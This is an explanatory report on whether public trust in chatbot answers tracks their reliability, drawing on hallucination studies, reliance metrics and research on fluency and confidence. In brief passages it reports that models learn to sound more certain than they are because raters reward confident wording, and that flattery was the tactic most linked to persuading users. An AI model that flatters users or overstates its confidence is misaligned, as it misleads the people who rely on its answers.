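# Public trust in fluent, unchecked AI answers and its effects on trust in institutions

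## What does it mean for trust in AI answers to be calibrated?

Trust in a chatbot is calibrated when it rises and falls with the chatbot's reliability from one system to another, from one topic to another and, hardest of all, from one answer to the next. Engineers and psychologists developed this idea before chatbots existed, for autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. They answer nearly every question in fluent prose, including questions about symptoms, contracts, recipes and refunds. Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text, and it does not depend on whether the text is true. Some fluent answers are hallucinations, plausible statements that are false or that the system's source does not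 support.

Suppose a passenger wants to move a flight by a day and asks the chatbot on the airline's website what the change will cost. The chatbot answers that changes are free up to 24 hours before departure and cost $75 after that. The passenger can't tell from the wording whether the airline has such a rule, because a hallucinated 24-hour limit could be written just as clearly and in just as helpful a tone. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on people who use AI to get something done, notes that right and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. To judge the answer, the passenger needs something outside the text, such as the fare conditions, a phone call to the airline or their memory of the last time.

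### Trust, verification and reliance

When we say the passenger trusts the chatbot, we could mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. It treats reliance as a behaviour, so the passenger relies on the answer by acting on it. In its account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the user's confidence in their own judgement also influence this process. The passenger might therefore have little trust in the chatbot and still wait until the day before departure to rebook, because the phone queue is an hour long.

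Trustworthiness is a property of the chatbot and the airline, and it doesn't depend on how the passenger feels about them. Lee and See sort the evidence for it into performance (what a system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Most passengers don't know whether the chatbot has been right before, whether it looks up the fare rules or composes an answer without them, or whether the airline installed it to inform customers or to reduce phone calls.

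Blanchard and colleagues add two steps that studies of reliance tend to skip, skepticism and verification. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need a check. Verification is checking it against another source, which may not reveal the error. For example, a passenger checking an answer about a ticket might read the fare conditions for a different ticket class and come away reassured. A user can also doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or reject it without checking. Nearly every study in their review measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. When fewer people in an experiment follow a wrong answer, it is therefore often unclear whether they caught the mistake or just became warier of everything.

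*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's scores on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in the scores accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence also tended to report relying on the system less. A poll of attitudes is therefore weak evidence about who acts on AI answers, and even weaker evidence about whether they are right to do so.

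Some philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI answers. Karen Jones, whose view is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents. Lee and See avoid the dispute by using "agent" to include automation as well as people. The measurements below are counts of behaviour, so they depend little on who is right.

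### Why more trust is the wrong aim

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, writing about politicians, doctors and banks, has argued for over two decades against the view, common in companies and governments, that low trust is the problem and more trust is the cure. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she writes, "More trust is not an intelligent aim." People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, were harmed by trusting him. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and not the rest, which requires first judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Polls miss this kind of judgement when they ask whether people trust schoolteachers without saying what for, since a person might trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus.

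The argument applies fairly well to chatbots. "Do you trust AI?" is a worse question than the one about schoolteachers, because a single chatbot will rewrite a letter, add up a bill and advise on chest pain. Honesty is harder to apply, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to intend to deceive, though an airline can certainly intend to.

O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from the BBC's Reith Lectures, that well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry, which means asking questions, going back to the source and seeing how its claims hold up. People can ask a chatbot endless questions, but the second answer comes from the same system as the first. O'Neill points out that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to its credibility, and asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is much like reading another copy. O'Neill also grants that nobody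 can check everything, and that a person with proof doesn't need trust. Calibration therefore matters most for the answers people leave unchecked.

Trusting a system too much or too little does damage. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Overtrust, in which trust exceeds what the system can do, tends to lead to misuse, as on the ship, and distrust tends to lead to disuse, as in the mill.

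Lee and See use "calibration" narrowly, to mean that the overall level of trust matches the overall capability of the system. They treat resolution and specificity as separate properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so if a user trusts an excellent system about as much as a poor one, that trust has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole. In this report, "calibrated trust" includes all three properties. The passenger may have an accurate view of airline chatbots in general and still not know whether to trust the answer about the $75.

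It is easy to confuse how much depends on an answer with how reliable the answer is. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and report that some adjust their trust to the stakes. One respondent trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues count this as calibration, but it seems closer to good sense about consequences, because an answer does not become less likely to be true when more depends on it. Higher stakes reduce the risk of error a user can accept, and so justify more checking. A user who is sure of every unimportant answer has poorly calibrated trust, even if the mistakes do little harm.

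### Measuring reliance

Since reliance is behaviour, researchers can count it. The two basic measures are error rates:

overreliance = P(follow | AI wrong) = wrong answers followed ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = P(reject | AI right) = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

In a hypothetical case, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its users, working alone, get half of any set of questions right. When they reject an answer from the AI, they use their own instead.

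User A accepts every AI answer and scores 80. User B has heard that AI makes mistakes and rejects 20 answers at random. On average, 16 of those were right and 4 were wrong. B keeps 64 right answers from the AI, gets 10 more right by working out the other 20 alone, and scores 74. User C also rejects 20, but 15 of them are wrong. C keeps 75 right answers, gets 10 more right the same way, and scores 85.

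| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rejected | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers among them | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Overreliance | 100% | 80% | 25% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 100% | 80% | 94% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| Final score | 80 | 74 | 85 |

B relies on the AI less than A does and has a lower rate of overreliance but does worse, so relying less on the AI does not necessarily improve results. B and C reject the same number of answers and end up 11 points apart only because they reject different ones. Rejecting a group of answers improves the score only if the user would do better on that group than the AI did. For users who are right half the time, more than half of the rejected answers must be wrong. A user who could spot all 20 errors would score 90, the highest score possible here. *A Decision Theoretic Framework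 for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends judging results against the human alone (50 here), the AI alone (80) and the best possible combination of the two (90). On that scale, C has achieved half of the possible gain over the AI alone.

The table's other two measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who saw a flaw in simple error rates. Suppose a person ends up with the AI's wrong answer. The AI may have talked them out of a right one, or they may have made the same mistake already. The final answer looks identical. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again, and they count only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

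relative AI reliance = times the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the user kept their own right answer ÷ times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and neither means much alone. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random 30% of the time will have a relative AI reliance of 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right. They add up to 1 for User A and User B, and to 1.69 for User C. The excess over 1 reflects how well the user tells right advice from wrong.

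Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to say which hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI system, and chose the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer about 72% of the time when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants still switched 28% of the time when the AI was wrong, almost as often as when it was right, which casts some doubt on that reading. They mostly stuck to their first answer. When the system also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the switching rates were 39% when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, a modest gain at the edge of statistical significance. Average trust in the AI, on a seven-point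 scale, was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40), so a survey of trust would not have detected the change in behaviour.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), has a similar problem. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will raise that share, so User A would score highly on this measure.

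Researchers have not agreed on a single measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simple error rates, ten used Schemmer's approach and two used a third. The choice matters most when the user and the AI are both wrong from the start and the user stays wrong. The simple error rates count this case as overreliance, while Schemmer's approach excludes it. Excluding it is reasonable when studying whether the AI changed someone's mind, but it hides the harm done when a chatbot confirms a mistake the user might otherwise have looked into. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people looked less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion.

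These formulas also all assume that an answer is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct, or can concern a relationship or a career, where no answer key exists. The airline's reply contained two claims, and perhaps only the one about the fee was right. Researchers can score such an answer claim by claim, but it is hard to see what they would score in the career advice.

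### Calibrated on average, or answer by answer

User C needs some way to pick out the bad answers. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish errors that follow a pattern, which people can learn to spot, from random errors, which they cannot. If all errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than you on average, and never if it is worse. User A is then doing as well as anyone can, and B's scattered doubt only lowers B's score. Errors in fluent prose may seem random to a reader who has only the text, even when they follow a pattern that an expert would recognise.

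The model itself might supply what the text lacks. Language models assign probabilities as they produce text, and developers can derive from these, or simply ask the model for, a level of confidence in each answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that are correct. For every level of confidence *c*:

P(answer correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. This is a good property, but it is not enough. If the model gives each of its answers to the 100 questions 80% confidence and gets 80 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which 20 to reject. A second model also gets 80 right, but it gives 80 of its answers 95% confidence, of which 76 are right, and the other 20 answers 20% confidence, of which 4 are right. The two models are equally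 well calibrated, but a user who rejects the second model's low-confidence answers scores 86.

A model can also be very badly calibrated and still give its better answers higher confidence. Suppose a third model gives the same answers as the second, but with 99% confidence on the good group and 90% on the bad one. Only a fifth of the answers it marks at 90% are right. A user who has learned that 90% is a bad sign scores 86 again, while a user who takes the number at face value follows every answer and scores 80.

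Users can also be right in two ways, about the system as a whole and about individual answers. Someone who expects a chatbot to be correct four times in five, and finds that it is, has an accurate view of the system. User A and User B could both hold that view, but neither would know from it which answers to doubt. The passenger at the airline's website has less to work with than any of these users, because the passenger saw no number, only two sentences that could read the same at 95% confidence as at 20%.

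## How often are AI answers wrong, and why do the wrong ones sound sure?

No single figure covers how often AI answers are wrong. Tests published since late 2025 put the share of bad answers anywhere from under 10% to almost half. The results vary largely because the testers asked different questions and counted different things as bad.

### The broadcasters' study of news answers

The highest figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected over 3,000 answers. The headline results are based on 2,709 answers to a shared list of 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"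 Journalists at the broadcasters rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, keeping opinion apart from fact, and not adding a slant missing from the cited source.

*Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), a press release from the EBU, reports that 45% of the AI answers studied had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant problems with accuracy, which include misquotation, appeared in 20% of answers, so a reader who takes 45% as the share of false answers would greatly overestimate it. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and could include true claims linked to pages that didn't support them. Missing context accounted for 14%.

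Excluding Gemini lowers the average from 45% to about 34%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems (18% to 22%).

The design is open to several objections. Every prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Ordinary users rarely do this, and it probably made sourcing failures more likely. The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and get part of the blame when an AI summary is wrong. They also applied an editor's standard. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, for example, objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience" because the source had said "preparation", a change many readers would accept. News is also a hard subject because the right answer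 changes. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Still, a fifth of the answers had serious factual problems, which is a lot, and some of the errors were unambiguous. Weeks after Pope Francis died, Copilot named him as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

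Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Answers were already showing signs of improvement by mid-2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in six months, though the samples were small and the BBC had tested paid versions of some assistants the first time. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still reported the 2025 figures.

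### Measurements from 2026

The best recent test of an everyday AI product is of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to run 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The AI system Oumi used to grade the answers can also make mistakes. These are fair points, but Google's own tests gave broadly similar results. In those tests, its model Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search, and Google said that AI Overviews did better because they draw on search.

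Without search, models answer from what they learned in training, and they have improved at this very quickly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, and declining to answer doesn't affect it. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above 0. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67.

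Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate, and for Google's Gemini 4 models it is 4%. That is impressive, but the rate measures how well a model avoids wrong answers, not how much it knows, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

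Short factual questions with one right answer are also the easiest kind to grade. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some about voter ID and asylum support. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found reliable answers to many of them, but some chatbots gave outdated figures as current or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British government services and found that answers varied enormously in quality, with a long tail of bad ones. Someone asking about capital gains tax could not tell from an average error rate how bad the worst answers are.

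Chatbots sometimes do better than older tools. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* that chatbots beat search engines in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Why errors come out in good prose

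Developers first train a language model to predict text. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a reference book follow patterns that recur millions of times, so the model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out from a pattern, and it may appear in the training text only once or never. The model has still learned how sentences about birthdays are written, so it can produce a well-formed one even if the date is wrong.

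For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month form, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, but his birthday is in autumn.

They also prove a theorem about how many such errors to expect. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random plausible errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. A statement passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then the rate at which the model generates errors is tied to how badly it sorts:

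generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cut-off. If an error passes as valid, the model gives it enough probability to write it sometimes. If a valid statement fails, a calibrated model must have put the missing probability elsewhere, mostly on errors, because there are so many more of them (a person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates). The factor of 2 arises because each half of the test contributes half of the sorting error.

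This gives a rule of thumb for facts without any pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. There must therefore be another reason why chatbots so seldom say "I don't know."

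### Why guessing pays

After the first stage, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers, and they compare versions on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

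while abstaining scores 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, so it beats abstaining, and so does a guess with a 1% chance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score of a guess becomes

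*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is above *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess at 10% | Guess at 60% | Guess at 80% | Guess at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual scoring) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

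(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 0.75 threshold, apparently by mistake, since the formula gives 3.) The net score on AA-Omniscience matches the row with a penalty of 1. Even a model that followed that rule perfectly would answer questions it was 60% sure about, and get 40% of them wrong.

OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* shows how the scoring method can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4.

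Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from scoring. Kalai and colleagues have shown what the best strategy is on such tests, but not that developers' use of the tests produced the behaviour. A model can also only abstain wisely if it has some way to tell its bad answers from its good ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can do this well enough. They argue that most gains in accuracy on factual questions have come from storing more facts, and few from better recognising which facts the model doesn't know.

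Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Published results for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and has a discrimination of 0.71. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 39 of its 75 right answers, or 52%. Even with a discrimination of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of them. Companies are often unwilling to lose that many right answers, so their models answer instead of abstaining.

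The SimpleQA figures are somewhat more encouraging than the simulation. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more than o4-mini and got only 2 fewer right. If o4-mini had abstained on 51 of its answers at random, it would have lost about 12 right ones. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it suggests that o4-mini gave many answers that a better-trained model could have withheld. Incentives may explain much of the fall from 75 wrong answers to 26. The remaining 26, which still outnumber the 22 right answers, look more like the problem that Yona and colleagues describe.

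### Internal confidence and stated confidence

A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to an answer. Its stated confidence, the only kind users see, is how sure its wording sounds, from "I'm 90% sure" to a flat assertion.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave the option it chose. Across individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, which is close to no relationship. Ratings often clustered near the top of the scale.

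A model's internal confidence is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is true, but it seems to be a better guide than the confidence the model expresses. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several confidence signals across seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by consistency (how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly) and then verbal expressions such as "probably". Stated percentages were the worst, although they look the most precise. Calibration was also better in English than in the other six languages, so these signals may be even less reliable for users who ask in another language.

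Some of the mismatch between models' confidence and their accuracy appears to arise in the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. Studies of stated confidence conflict. Zhang and colleagues found it worse calibrated in models trained to follow instructions than in the base versions, while Terranova and colleagues found that such training improved its calibration. Human preferences are one plausible reason for overconfident wording. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the raters whose preferences guide training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn reward by sounding sure.

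The broadcasters saw the result in 2025, when the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. Asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied "This is a misconception" and suggested that the user might have been thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

Developers can narrow the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, at least in small models under laboratory conditions. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), special training reduced Llama-3-8B's overconfidence from 52 percentage points to 4.5. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates accuracy from a model's internal activity and steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

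Even a model that always expressed its confidence accurately could mislead users, because it can be confident in something false. Yona and colleagues define a confident answer as one that the model would probably repeat if asked again. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays fail that test, as a user would see by asking three times in fresh conversations. But a model that had learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page would pass every time. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", and the only remedy they offer is for the model to learn more.

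### Fewer errors, harder to spot

Lower error rates are good for users, but they also give people fewer of the experiences that teach them to doubt. Suppose users each check 20 answers from an AI search summary and catch every error. At 85% accuracy, only 4% of them would find no errors. At 91%, 15% would find none, and at 97%, more than half would. Those users would have good evidence that the system is usually right, but they wouldn't know where it goes wrong.

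The remaining errors also tend to be less obvious. The broadcasters' results showed assistants doing better on stable, simple facts than on developing stories and disputed claims, and *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement. Readers can easily catch an answer that names the wrong pope, but it is harder to notice when an otherwise correct account of a tax rule leaves out an exception. Yona and colleagues expect such errors to become harder to catch as answers become more sophisticated.

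Chatbots used to show their limits by refusing to answer some questions, but they now rarely refuse. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its news questions in August 2024 and none a year later, once they could search the web.

In Oumi's test, the answers became more accurate, but their links became less useful for checking them. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October 2025 and 56% in February 2026. Combined with the accuracy rates, these figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. Users who followed the links were therefore less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer in February than in October, and might reasonably have concluded that following them was a waste of time.

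The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that 90% accuracy is probably enough for most users to stop clicking through to the source. This is a commentator's guess, but if it is right, users could act on more wrong answers even as accuracy improves. Suppose a user checks half of all answers when 15% are wrong, and catches every error in that half. That user acts on about 7.5 wrong answers in every 100. If the same user stops checking once the error rate falls to 9%, the number rises to 9.

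## Why do fluent answers seem more reliable than they are?

The passenger on the airline's website has to judge the answer mostly by how clearly it reads, how sure it sounds, and whether anyone would want to mislead them. People learn to use these cues with one another, where they work well enough. They are less reliable with a language model, because its wrong answers can have the same cues as its right ones. Most of the evidence on ease of reading and on people's tendency to believe statements by default comes from human speakers or printed trivia, so applying it to AI is largely an inference.

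### Ease of reading

In a typical experiment on fluency, people rate how likely a series of trivia statements are to be true. They give a statement a higher rating if they have seen it before, if it rhymes, or if it stands out clearly from its background. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, review these studies and argue that readers take the ease of processing a statement as a sign that it is true. The effect is modest. In one of the studies, students called 59% of repeated statements true, although half of all the statements in the experiment were false.

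Reber and Unkelbach also argue that readers are usually right to use this cue. By Bayes' theorem,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

If repetition makes false statements just as easy to read as true ones, the fluency terms in Bayes' rule cancel, leaving P(true | fluent) = P(true). A person who mostly sees true statements will then usually be right to believe the fluent ones. True statements are also likely to become more fluent than false ones. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and countless incorrect ones, so people see the correct figure repeatedly but seldom see the same incorrect one twice.

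A language model can state any wrong height in the same familiar sentence as the right one, so fluency no longer helps a reader decide which answers to doubt. If 91% of the model's answers are right, a reader who believes every fluent answer will be right 91% of the time, the same as a reader who believes every answer.

Readers also can't count on a false answer feeling harder to read. In five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people judged statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, its actual truth made no such difference.

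Ease of understanding seems to make statements more believable than a clear font does. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), people rated the truth of statements on a six-point scale. The average rating rose from 4.09 to 4.52 when they had already seen the same content in different words, but only from 4.26 to 4.36 when the statements were printed in high contrast. This is a concern for chatbot users because chatbots are very good at making things easy to understand. However, the participants judged single sentences, and several paragraphs of advice might affect readers differently.

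People can learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements in which all the easy-to-read ones were obviously false, and afterwards they judged easy-to-read statements less likely to be true. But they could recognise the falsehoods during the training, while chatbot users often can't tell when an answer is false.

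### Belief by default

Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, proposes that people believe what others tell them, without even considering that they perhaps shouldn't, unless something makes them suspicious. If that is right, many users never think to question AI answers. The default saves effort, since nobody could assess every claim they hear, and it is rarely wrong because, as Levine argues in IAI's *When to believe lies*, people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive. A listener can therefore save suspicion for people with a motive to deceive, such as someone selling a used car.

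A chatbot that invents a fare rule isn't lying and gains nothing by it, so a user looking for a motive won't find one. People also expect speakers to say only what they believe, a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quality. When a clerk quotes a fee of $75, the customer can reasonably assume that the clerk got the figure from somewhere. A language model may produce an equally exact figure without any basis.

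Psychologists dispute whether this default exists. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare it with a rival account in which people have no automatic preference for belief and weigh the information they have by how telling it seems. On Levine's theory, a chatbot user needs something to trigger doubt, while on the rival account they need better information. Both theories are about people lying to people. For chatbots, there is some indirect support. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Anderl and colleagues in which people found information more credible as conversation than as static text, and became worse at spotting inaccuracies.

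### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Someone who says "I'm certain the office closes at four" has usually seen the sign on the door. People also have a reason not to bluff, because those who are often certain and wrong lose credibility. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on human advisers in which people relied more on those whose confidence matched their accuracy.

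A chatbot faces no penalty for sounding certain, and its stated confidence is at best a rough guide to its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models consistently assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Some wrong answers got close to 0% confidence when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's.

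### The presumption that machines are objective

The machine heuristic is the assumption that machines are neutral and exact. This is sensible for calculators and thermometers, which have no stake in the result and give the same reading every time. But language models learn from human writing, human raters' preferences shape their tone, and they can answer the same question about someone's birthday with three different dates.

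It is less clear that people trust machines more than they trust other people. Jones and colleagues describe older studies in which people trusted computers too little, and others in which they trusted them too much. In their own experiments, participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes, and then answered again. They went along with language-model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good track record also helped the models more than it helped the humans.

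This fits the machine heuristic, but the models may simply have argued better. In another of the experiments, some participants saw only a line saying which answer the AI assistant thought was correct, and this persuaded people much less than a conversation did. If knowing that an answer came from a machine were enough to persuade people, the line should have worked nearly as well, so I would put more weight on the conversation itself.

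 The tactic most closely associated with success was flattery.

### What users think a model knows

If users judge by such cues, they should overrate answers in which the model had low confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with questions from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's internal confidence but did not show it to participants. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

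Calibration error sorts these estimates into bands and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

A score of 0 is perfect. The table also gives discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
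| Calibration error: users, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: users, default wording | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination: users, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

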